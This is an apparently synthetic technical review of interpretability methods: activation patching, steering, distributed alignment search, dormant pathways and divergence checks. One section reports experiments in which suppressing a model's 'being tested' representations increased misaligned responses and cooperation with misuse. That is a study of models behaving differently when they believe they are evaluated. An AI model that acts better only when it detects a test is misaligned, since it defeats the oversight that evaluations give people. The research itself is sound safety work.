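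Concept injection can't pass the test that supports the reasoning result, because no ordinary prompt injects a concept. The detection rate also depends heavily on the wording. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered the average accuracy on runs with and without injection from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

In October 2026, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, proposed an explanation of why the same push works in one context and fails in another. Let $v$ be a small push at some point in the network, $J$ the matrix that converts it into changes in the logits, and $p$ the current probabilities. Let $r$ have an entry of 1 for every token that expresses the concept and 0 for every other token. The change in the concept's total probability is approximately the covariance of $r$ and $Jv$, weighted by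 $p$, which splits into three factors:

$$\Delta P(\text{concept})\approx\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

Capacity is how much the push changes the output. Responsiveness is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. It is low if the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. Alignment is whether the change favours the concept over other tokens.

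Suppose the concept is "green", which has a probability of 10%, and "white" has a probability of 50%:

| Push | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in P("green") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the "green" logit by 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.018 |
| Raises the "green" logit by 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.00018 |
| Raises the "white" logit by 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.3 | −0.33 | −0.010 |
| Raises the "green" logit by 0.2 when "green" has a probability of 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.01 | 1 | +0.00002 |

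In the last row, capacity falls along with responsiveness because it weights each logit change by the token's probability, so the factors are not fully independent.

Shafran and Geva tested the account on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They forced a direction for each concept at various points in 16,000 passages of web text, then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the rise in the concept's probability by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, forcing the direction could make the concept less likely.

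The best direction for a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical. A direction taken from one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. A failed push is therefore weak evidence that a component has no influence, since the same push might succeed in another context. This account largely fits the behavior of the door units, if the later layers can easily add a door to a wall but can hardly add one to the sky.

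These results weaken the usual control, a random direction of equal length. At any point, the four models were sensitive to only a small set of directions, equivalent to about 1% of the dimensions, and a random direction mostly misses them. Directions computed from examples of a concept had 90.4% more capacity than random ones, so they could outperform a random push only because they disturb the output more. Making the random push about 1.9 times as long would equalise capacity on average and make the comparison fairer.

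Experimenters can also vary the strength of the intervention and look for an effect while the model's text is still fluent. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, while the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. Stronger interventions moved more probability to unlikely tokens, especially in Llama and Mistral, but by then the text had deteriorated. These results partly answer the objection that forcing can produce anything. However, the top 2.5% of Llama-3.1's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens, which can include many continuations that the model would rarely choose.

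A smooth dose curve doesn't show that the effect is natural either. Forcing unit C in the toy network's clean run lowers the output linearly, but no input produces the resulting state. The intervention may act through a dormant pathway, or the effect may come from moving activations away from their natural values. Fluent text is compatible with both explanations.

Because the three-factor account uses derivatives, it misses the same effects as attribution patching. It assigns a capacity of zero to any push at the input of a unit below its threshold, such as unit C.

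### Suppressing representations of being tested

AI developers use the same methods to check whether a model behaves differently when the input looks like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes one such experiment. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that later in training, the model wrote more often that it might be in a test, and features related to evaluations became more active. Researchers then steered the model away from these features and from directions that separate prompts about real and fictional scenarios. The model wrote less often about being tested, and some of these interventions increased misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on LessWrong, gives the misalignment rate as 0% before the intervention and 8% after it.

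Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The tests included automated audits of the model's behaviour, agentic scenarios, measures of deception and sycophancy, and LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. According to the system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the representations modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse but had limited effects on the other evaluations.

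The range of tests is a partial control, because general damage to the model would probably have shown up in more of them. But the intervention could still have damaged only how the model handles harmful requests. To rule that out, the researchers would need to know that equally disruptive pushes along unrelated directions don't make the model more cooperative with misuse.

Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse after release than it is in ordinary tests. Or the representation may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also be active when a real user makes a harmful request. The intervention would then overstate the risk, because it removes a protection that the released model would still have.

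Mowshowitz says the second possibility should not be very hard to test. One could measure the same features on misuse attempts from ordinary use. If the features are as active there as in the audits, suppressing them doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, but if they are nearly inactive, the suppressed model is a better guide to what the released model would do.

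## The dispute over effects produced through dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues showed that activation patching can change a network's output through a pathway the network doesn't otherwise use. This can happen when an experimenter patches only part of an activation, because the patched part and the untouched remainder can form a state that no input produces. Taking the replacement values from an actual run of the network, which makes patching look safer than forcing, doesn't always prevent this.

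### Disconnected and dormant directions

Suppose an experimenter patches along a single direction, a vector $v$ of length 1. Let $h_b$ be the activation in the run that the experimenter alters (the base run) and $h_s$ the activation in the run that supplies the new value (the source run). The patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_b+(v\cdot h_s-v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

It has the source run's value along $v$ and the base run's value in every perpendicular direction.

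This patch can change the answer only if the two runs differ along $v$ and a change along $v$ can reach the output. Makelov and colleagues noticed that two unrelated directions can supply these two properties. A disconnected direction can supply the difference between the runs, and a dormant direction can supply the influence on the output. Patching along either one alone does nothing, because each lacks the other's property. Their normalised sum has both properties:

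$$v_{\text{sum}}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}}+v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The disconnected half makes the two runs differ along $v_{\text{sum}}$. The patch then adds that difference along all of $v_{\text{sum}}$, including the dormant half.

A small linear network shows this in numbers. Its three hidden units are $h=(x,0,x)$ and its output is $2h_2+h_3$, so the output always equals the input $x$. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ gives:

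| What the experimenter patches | $h$ after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, both completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The sum direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the value along the sum direction is $5/\sqrt2$ in the source run and $1/\sqrt2$ in the base run. The patch adds the difference, $4/\sqrt2$, times the direction, which raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2 each. The second unit now contributes 4 to the output, and the third still contributes 1. The result is the same as patching $h_3$ would give, although $h_3$ keeps its base value.

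An equal mix of the disconnected and dormant directions produces the largest push along the dormant one. If the mixed direction makes an angle $\alpha$ with the disconnected direction, the push is proportional to $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45°.

### How distributed alignment search finds a direction

Nobody would choose the sum direction by hand, but a method that learns which direction to patch might find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the best-known method of this kind, starts from a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. For the IOI task, the hypothesis might be that the network computes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then uses this to select the other name.

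The experimenter picks a place in the network and the number $k$ of directions that should hold the hypothesised variable. DAS then learns a rotation of the activation space there. For each pair of base and source prompts, it rotates both activations, replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. The hypothesis predicts an answer after this swap, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make that answer more likely while the network's weights stay fixed.

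The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched network gives the predicted answer. Neither this score nor the training loss depends on how the patch produces the answer. In the linear network, the sum direction would score as well as $h_3$.

### A direction in an idle MLP layer

Makelov and colleagues ran DAS with $k=1$ on GPT-2 small to look for the variable that records the order of the names. They searched the neuron activations of the layer-8 MLP and the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final token. The MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but had made no significant contribution in Wang and colleagues' study. The residual stream carries the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers.

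Many directions in the MLP's activation space are disconnected from its output. The down-projection turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so it sends at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of that space, to zero.

The table shows the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed and, in brackets, the percentage of answers that changed to the wrong name. When a patch removed more than 100% of the logit difference, the average logit difference favoured the wrong name.

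| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| DAS direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole activation that contains it makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction's disconnected part has length 0.65 and the rest has length 0.75, close to the equal mix the theory predicts. Patching the disconnected part alone has no effect, but removing it from the direction reduces the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%.

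Simple overfitting is unlikely to explain this, because the test sentences used a template, names, places and objects that did not occur in training. The result also doesn't depend on using a single direction, since intervening on a 100-dimensional subspace of the same MLP removed 62% of the logit difference.

In the most telling experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the neurons of an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. The direction they found reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so DAS can succeed in a layer because of its position in the network.

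They expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The down-projection can write to every direction in the stream, so some pattern of neuron activity will imitate the signal. The neurons also read from the stream, so their activity usually differs between the two kinds of prompt, and much of that difference falls in the disconnected dimensions. DAS can find such a direction by combining this difference with the pattern that imitates the signal.

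Makelov and colleagues used the residual stream as their example of success. No direction there is disconnected from everything downstream, so they counted a direction as disconnected if it does not affect where the three name movers attend. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction hardly weakened the patch. The S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction, which also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (about 0.03 is typical for random directions). Every earlier result at the final token must pass through the residual stream, so no earlier component's signal can bypass the patch. They recommend using DAS at bottlenecks like this one and also checking the mechanism by other means.

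### Factual recall and rank-one edits

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. Patching along a DAS direction in an MLP layer could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished when the experimenters removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

Makelov and colleagues used this to explain a puzzle about editing facts. ROME, a method from 2022, changes a fact by adding a matrix of rank one to an MLP's down-projection:

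$$W'=W+ab^{\top}$$

For a neuron activation $h$, the edit adds $(b^{\top}h)\,a$ to the layer's output. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

An intervention on the activations can do nearly the same thing. Subtracting $(v^{\top}h)\,v$ from $h$, with $v$ now of any length, adds $-(v^{\top}h)\,Wv$ to the output. This matches the edit if $Wv$ points along $a$ and $-v^{\top}h$ rises and falls with $b^{\top}h$. The best match has the form

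$$v=\alpha W^{+}a+u,\qquad Wu=0$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. The first term determines what the intervention writes. The second is disconnected, so it can take whatever value makes the intervention respond to the right activations. In layers 20 to 35, the resulting interventions closely resembled the ROME edits. Without $u$, they closed less than a thousandth of the gap between the new answer's original probability and certainty.

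An edit can therefore succeed by connecting information that the layer carried but never used. In the linear network, raising the weight on $h_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the output from $x$ to $2x$, although $h_1$ had no influence before the edit. Makelov and colleagues don't count this against ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer had stored the fact.

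### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue mainly that the test for an illusion, which removes a direction's disconnected part, also rules out explanations that both sides accept.

Their example is $h_3$ in the linear network. The output weights are $(0,2,1)$, and any direction perpendicular to them is disconnected. The direction $(0,0,1)$ therefore splits into a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along the full direction gives an output of 5, but patching with the connected part alone gives 1.8, which is only 20% of the effect. The test would therefore label $h_3$ an illusion, even though it obviously carries the network's signal.

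This calculation leaves the connected part at its short length. Makelov and colleagues instead describe patching along the subspace it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the result worse for $h_3$, but the output becomes exactly 5 and $h_3$ passes. Their objection still holds, because the sum direction passes too. Its connected part points the same way as that of $h_3$, so the two connected parts are identical after rescaling. Without rescaling, the sum direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$. Neither version of the test can identify the right direction in this network.

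Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to geometry. Inputs move activations along certain directions, later weights ignore certain others, and the two sets need not be perpendicular. A faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part, which later weights ignore. The researchers agree that directions like the one in the layer-8 MLP will be common, but consider them an ordinary feature of how networks represent things.

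They also point out that the linear network has more than one correct description. Rotating the first two axes splits its output into three terms:

$$x=\underbrace{x}_{(1,1,0)/\sqrt2}\;-\;\underbrace{x}_{(-1,1,0)/\sqrt2}\;+\;\underbrace{x}_{(0,0,1)}$$

In this description, the sum direction and $h_3$ each carry a copy of the input, and a third direction cancels one of the copies. Makelov and colleagues concede that in this network the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes.

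In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. On the IOI task, the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, and they regard this low accuracy as a failure to find any relevant structure. They object that the logit difference can fall sharply while behaviour barely changes. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer.

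That example is far from what happened in GPT-2 small, where the intact logit difference averaged about 3.3. Removing 46.7% of that lowers it by roughly 1.5, which divides the odds in favour of the right name by more than four. A low accuracy score also doesn't show that a component holds no relevant structure. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the heads of layer 8 one at a time, every head scored 0%, including heads 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carriers of the position signal.

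Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction can succeed just by returning the source prompt's answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts in general. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others. Their criticism doesn't affect the IOI experiment, which used separate test sentences, or the algebra that connects patches with edits.

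### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides think the layer-8 MLP does little to represent the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues base this on the whole-layer patch, while Wu and colleagues base it on their own replication, in which DAS reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

The two groups disagree about what a successful patch is evidence of. Makelov and colleagues want to explain the computation a network performs on its inputs, and a pathway that only a patch can activate is not part of that computation. Wu and colleagues want interpretability methods to discover a network's causal structure, which includes its response to such patches. They would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

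The two sides also disagree about the choice of units. If every rotation of the activations is an equally good description, there is no reason to prefer $h_3$ to the sum direction. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real transformer, making the MLP direction look natural would require mixing the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They prefer to keep these separate, citing evidence that different kinds of component have different functions, such as attention heads moving information and MLPs recalling facts.

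Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a serious alternative explanation, that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the name order and whose effects cancel, so that patching the whole layer has no effect. They think this unlikely because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in every MLP between communicating components. The random-weights result also counts against it, since there is no reason to expect a random layer to contain a pair of meaningful signals.

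### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching along the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while patching the entire residual stream removed 123.6%. It is odd that the smaller patch had the larger effect, since the larger patch includes everything in it.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this happens, using whole-state patching as a reference. This method replaces the complete activation at a site and involves no training, so its effect is what the network itself transmits through that site for a given pair of inputs. They call any learned effect beyond this reference an excess.

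Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. To first order (ignoring curvature), patching along a direction $d$ changes the output by

$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

Adding this up over a full set of perpendicular directions gives $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the remaining directions together move the output back.

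In the linear network these sums are exact. Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ gives:

| Direction patched | $h$ after the patch | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | +4 |
| $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, −2, 1) | −4 |
| $(0,0,1)$ | (1, 0, 5) | +4 |
| All three | (5, 0, 5) | +4 |

The first two patches cancel because one raises $h_2$ by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, although no input changes $h_2$. The cancellation comes from splitting the activation in this way and need not reflect two opposing processes in the network.

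Other directions do even better. The largest effect belongs to the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, and its size is

$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta+\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

The largest effect here is 8.3, which would bring the patched output to 9.3, although the network outputs only 5 on the source input. The ratio of the largest effect to the effect of patching the whole activation is $\tfrac12(1+1/\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$. This ratio is 1 when the two are parallel, 1.5 at 60° and about 3.4 at 80°.

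When the change in the activation is at 90° to the direction that moves the output, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the best direction still does. This is the case Makelov and colleagues described if the change is disconnected and the direction that moves the output is dormant. Milder versions should be common wherever the two directions are far from parallel.

### Changing only the training objective

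A method that learns directions will find one with a larger effect than replacing the entire input if its objective rewards overshooting. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired answer. This loss keeps falling as the answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has matched the effect of replacing the entire input. A squared error with that effect as its target penalises overshooting and undershooting equally.

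Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on up to 90 tasks. They started each objective from the same random directions and patched the last layer's output at the final token. Everything after this point depends only on that vector, so patching the whole state there produces exactly the total effect, $T$.

With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ across models. With squared error, the median distance from $T$ was 3.0%.

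The geometry also predicted how far an effect could exceed $T$. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that moves the output was 79.7°. At that angle, the formula allows a direction's effect to reach 3.3 times $T$. The angle, computed before any training, predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. This calculation excludes Gemma-2-9B, which compresses its final logits and fits the first-order theory less well.

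DAS might instead have isolated a variable that some other difference between the prompts normally masks. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on subject–verb agreement, where the standard prompt pairs change the noun as well as its number ("senators" and "minister"). They built new pairs that changed only the number. Cross-entropy DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations, by about as much as before.

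Most of the cases without an excess fit the explanation too. In 28 cases, a direction could have exceeded $T$ but cross-entropy DAS did not exceed it. Twenty-seven of these came from one group of tasks, in which the answer to be replaced was "ever" and the models gave it a probability of well under 1%. Making an improbable word even less probable lowers the cross-entropy loss by almost nothing, so DAS left most of that possible effect unused.

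### Excess effects inside the network

At earlier sites, the experimenter has to measure the whole-state effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz did so for 18,221 combinations of layer and word position in six small models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 $T$.

DAS changed the output at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching a second part of the sentence in the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 $T$ and nine in ten below 0.43 $T$.

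The choice of target also mattered. Squared error with $T$ as the target produced nearly as much excess as cross-entropy, because most single sites transmit only a fraction of $T$. When the target was instead each site's own whole-state effect, the learned effects stayed close to that effect.

Training isn't necessary to produce an excess. A direction taken from the average difference between activations gave 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect, and one taken from the average gradient gave 0.93 times. The direction halfway between those two gave 2.11 times.

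Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in attention. Patching along a learned direction can make later heads attend to the patched word even when copying the word's whole activation would not. Freezing downstream attention weights removed 58% of DAS's total excess but only 10% of the total effect of copying the whole state.

### The CausalGym ranking

CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, ranks methods for locating concepts by how strongly their patches change the output, and it includes whole-state patching as a baseline. DAS outscored this baseline in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, and the median ratio of its score to the baseline's was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each size. Four methods that choose a direction from the activations, without training on the patch's effect, outscored the baseline in only 92 of 1,044 comparisons.

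Some of this gap between the methods came from a mistake in the benchmark's code, which swapped the base and source token positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this affected 19 tasks. After they corrected it, two of the simpler methods improved to nearly the level of whole-state patching, but DAS still outperformed whole-state patching on all 19 tasks at each of the five sizes they tested.

Ranking methods by effect size therefore favours the one optimised to produce the largest effect. Accuracy, the measure Wu and colleagues prefer, doesn't solve this problem, because when whole-state patching already changes every answer, a direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

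The comparison doesn't overturn every published result. On one CausalGym task, the path that the benchmark's creators inferred from DAS also appeared under whole-state patching. In an earlier study, a sentiment direction produced 109.8% of the whole-state effect. In a repeat, it produced 114.7%, but the interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction's effect may not exceed the whole-state effect.

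### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned effect. The experimenter first patches the whole activation at the site, alone and then together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and uses the site's larger effect as the reference. If the learned effect exceeds this reference, the excess shouldn't count as further evidence about the site. If the reference is indistinguishable from zero, the learned effect isn't evidence that the network uses the site. A final run with frozen attention shows how much of the learned effect depends on changing where later heads attend. The procedure takes at most five patched runs for each pair of inputs.

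They illustrate the check on a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the two versions of the sentence express opposite opinions. Effects are multiples of $T$:

| Site | DAS | Whole-state reference | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| Last layer, final token | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

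"Cherished" at layer 10 looks more important than "sweet" at layer 8 when judged by DAS alone, but the whole-state reference reverses that order. Nearly all of DAS's effect at "cherished" disappears when attention is held fixed.

These results make it hard to keep treating a larger learned effect as stronger evidence. They cover only base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and inside the network they cover only single directions. The first-order theory is also less reliable inside the network. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the maximum the theory predicted, mostly through attention. But the comparison doesn't rely on the theory, because it uses measured effects on both sides.

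The check measures the size of an effect, so an illusory direction can pass if its effect is the right size. In the linear network, patching the sum direction changes the output by 4, as much as patching all three units. The squared error from that value is the same for the sum direction as for $h_3$. The direction fails only if the experimenter defines the site as $h_1$ and $h_2$, whose whole-state effect is zero. The result depends on how the experimenter draws the component's boundary, which is partly what Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues disagree about.

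A reference of zero shows only that the site doesn't transmit the difference between these two inputs, given the state of everything else. A standby unit that is silent in both runs also gets a reference of zero. If that unit responds to a failure in an earlier layer, patching a second part of the same layer wouldn't reveal it. The check can therefore be evidence against the claim that a network uses a component on certain inputs, but it can't show that the component has no influence.

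Tanyel and Ayvaz do not settle how to interpret the excess. They note that nobody yet knows whether a natural input could activate the pathways that their learned directions use. If one could, those pathways would be part of the network's behaviour as well as the experimenter's intervention.

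## Whether a forced pathway can be told from the natural one

An experimenter can compare an altered run with natural ones to learn whether a successful intervention relied on the network's ordinary computation. The experimenter can check whether the new activation at the patched site resembles natural activations, or whether later components behave as they do on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues started with the patched site, studying divergence, the departure of an intervened activation from the distribution that natural inputs produce.

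### How a patch leaves the natural distribution

In their simplest case, the natural activations form a circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and an experimenter copies the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$. The result is $(1,1)$, which lies 1.41 from the centre. Each coordinate's value occurs in natural runs, but the two never occur together.

Grant and colleagues prove that most other shapes have the same problem. Copying one coordinate at a time can build any combination of naturally occurring values, so a region that copying never leaves must contain every combination. The only such convex region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Natural activations are unlikely to fill such a box, because features in real text tend to occur together. Copying the whole activation avoids the problem at the site itself, though the copy may still fit badly with the activations at other words.

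They then measured divergence for three common methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added an average difference vector that changes which attribute the model links to which entity and, separately, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In another Llama-based model, they patched with DAS. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly how far the points in one cloud must move on average to match another, minus the distance between two sets of natural activations.

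All three methods produced divergence. The difference vector did so even though it changed the model's behaviour as intended with high accuracy. The autoencoder's divergence came only from reconstruction error, since the experiment didn't change any features.

### Harmless divergence and the behavioural null-space

Some changes to an activation make no difference to anything that follows. If $\psi$ is the later computation and $X$ a set of activations, Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as the set of changes that never affect the result:

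$$\mathcal N(\psi,X)=\{v:\ \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for every }x\in X\}$$

Changes with no downstream effect include those along disconnected directions and some that only a nonlinear function removes. For example, pushing a neuron's input from −1 to −4 has no effect if the neuron outputs zero for every negative input.

Divergence can also be harmless along a direction that affects the output. Suppose later layers depend only on the sign of an activation's second coordinate, and natural activations include $(3,4)$ and $(1,1)$. Copying the second coordinate of $(1,1)$ into $(3,4)$ gives $(3,1)$, which may never occur naturally. The output doesn't change because the sign is still positive.

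Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. If a unit computes $h_1-h_2$, adding 1 to both inputs leaves its output the same, so the change is harmless to a claim about the output. But it matters for a claim about how much each input contributes, because one contribution rises by 1 and the other falls by 1. In a talk on the work, Grant and colleagues distinguish the claim of finding *a* pathway that does a job from that of finding *the* pathway that does it. An intervention that forces an unused route could support the first claim but not the second.

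### A small network with a dormant pathway

Grant and colleagues' term for a dormant pathway is "hidden pathway", and it covers single units and directions as well as larger subcircuits. They build one into a network with four inputs and three units:

$$U_1=\max(0,\,0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$

$$U_2=\max(0,\,h_2-0.5),\qquad U_3=\max(0,\,h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$.

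| Activation | $h$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $U_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

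Both patches change the answer to A. The first works only through $U_3$, which is zero on all four natural activations. The second works through $U_1$, which also produces the answer for one of the natural class-A activations.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class-A activations. This turns $U_3$ off and removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. But the same correction removes the effect of the second patch, which never used $U_3$. In both cases the nearest point is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,0)$, the average of the two class-A activations, and the network's score for that average is zero. An average of natural activations can therefore be unnatural, and losing an effect under this correction doesn't show that a dormant pathway produced it.

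A patch can also have an effect that appears only in another context. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and they illustrate it by adding a final layer and a number $c$ that stands for the context:

$$y_A=U_1+U_2+0.5\,U_3,\qquad y_B=0.25,\qquad y_C=U_3+c-1$$

The network answers with the highest-scoring class, and ties go to the class listed first. For the first patched activation, A and B tie at 0.25 and C scores $c-0.5$. The network answers A when $c=0$, as the experimenter hoped, but it answers C once $c$ exceeds 0.75. On the natural activations, $U_3$ is zero and the network doesn't answer C until $c$ exceeds 1.25 (Grant and colleagues put this threshold at 1). An experimenter who tested the patch only at $c=0$ would conclude that it only changed the answer from B to A.

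Ruling out such changes is impossible in practice because it would require testing every context. Grant and colleagues advise reporting any divergence outside the null-space and testing each intervention in several contexts. They also give an approximate procedure for classifying a divergence. It finds the nearest natural activations of the intended class, isolates the part of the patched activation that differs from them, and adds that part to many other natural activations. If the output hardly changes for any of them, the procedure classifies the divergence as harmless.

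### Training patches to stay close to natural activations

DAS normally learns only from the answers that its patches produce. Grant and colleagues add a second objective, the counterfactual latent loss, which rewards patched activations for resembling natural ones. Suppose a patch should produce the state "price too high, question about Tuesday". The experimenter collects natural activations from prompts where both of those things are true and averages them to get a target, $h_{CL}$. For a patched activation $\hat h$, the loss is

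$$\mathcal L_{CL}=\tfrac12\,\|\hat h-h_{CL}\|^2-\tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. The experimenter multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual DAS loss.

On the Llama-based model, giving the loss a small weight reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the patches. Grant and colleagues then tested a version of the loss that applies only to the directions DAS has identified as causal. They trained a small classifier on artificial activations with two meaningful features, ten classes and 16 dimensions of noise. Training the patch on the new loss alone reduced divergence along the two features from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% either way.

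The new loss, which lowered divergence, also gave higher accuracy than the usual loss when a patch was learned on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, each extra 0.1 of divergence was associated with a fall of 3.4 percentage points in accuracy on the new classes. The runs used three different objectives, which may have affected accuracy in other ways too.

The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. It also needs natural examples of each combination of variables, and in the Llama experiment Grant and colleagues had to generate extra prompts to get them. They acknowledge having no reliable way to identify harmful divergence.

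### Checks at the patched site

Some researchers now check their interventions by measuring how unusual the patched activation is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the unaltered ones and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. The high similarity may not show that the patched activations are natural, because 95% of the natural pairs in that study had a similarity of at least 0.997. When natural activations are this alike, a patch can change most of what distinguishes one input from another and still score above 0.99. The study also found that equally large disturbances at other token positions didn't have the same effect. This is good evidence against general disruption, but a specific dormant pathway could produce the same pattern.

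*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting models that score other models' responses, combines distance with effect size. It fits a Gaussian distribution to natural activations, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation $a$:

$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

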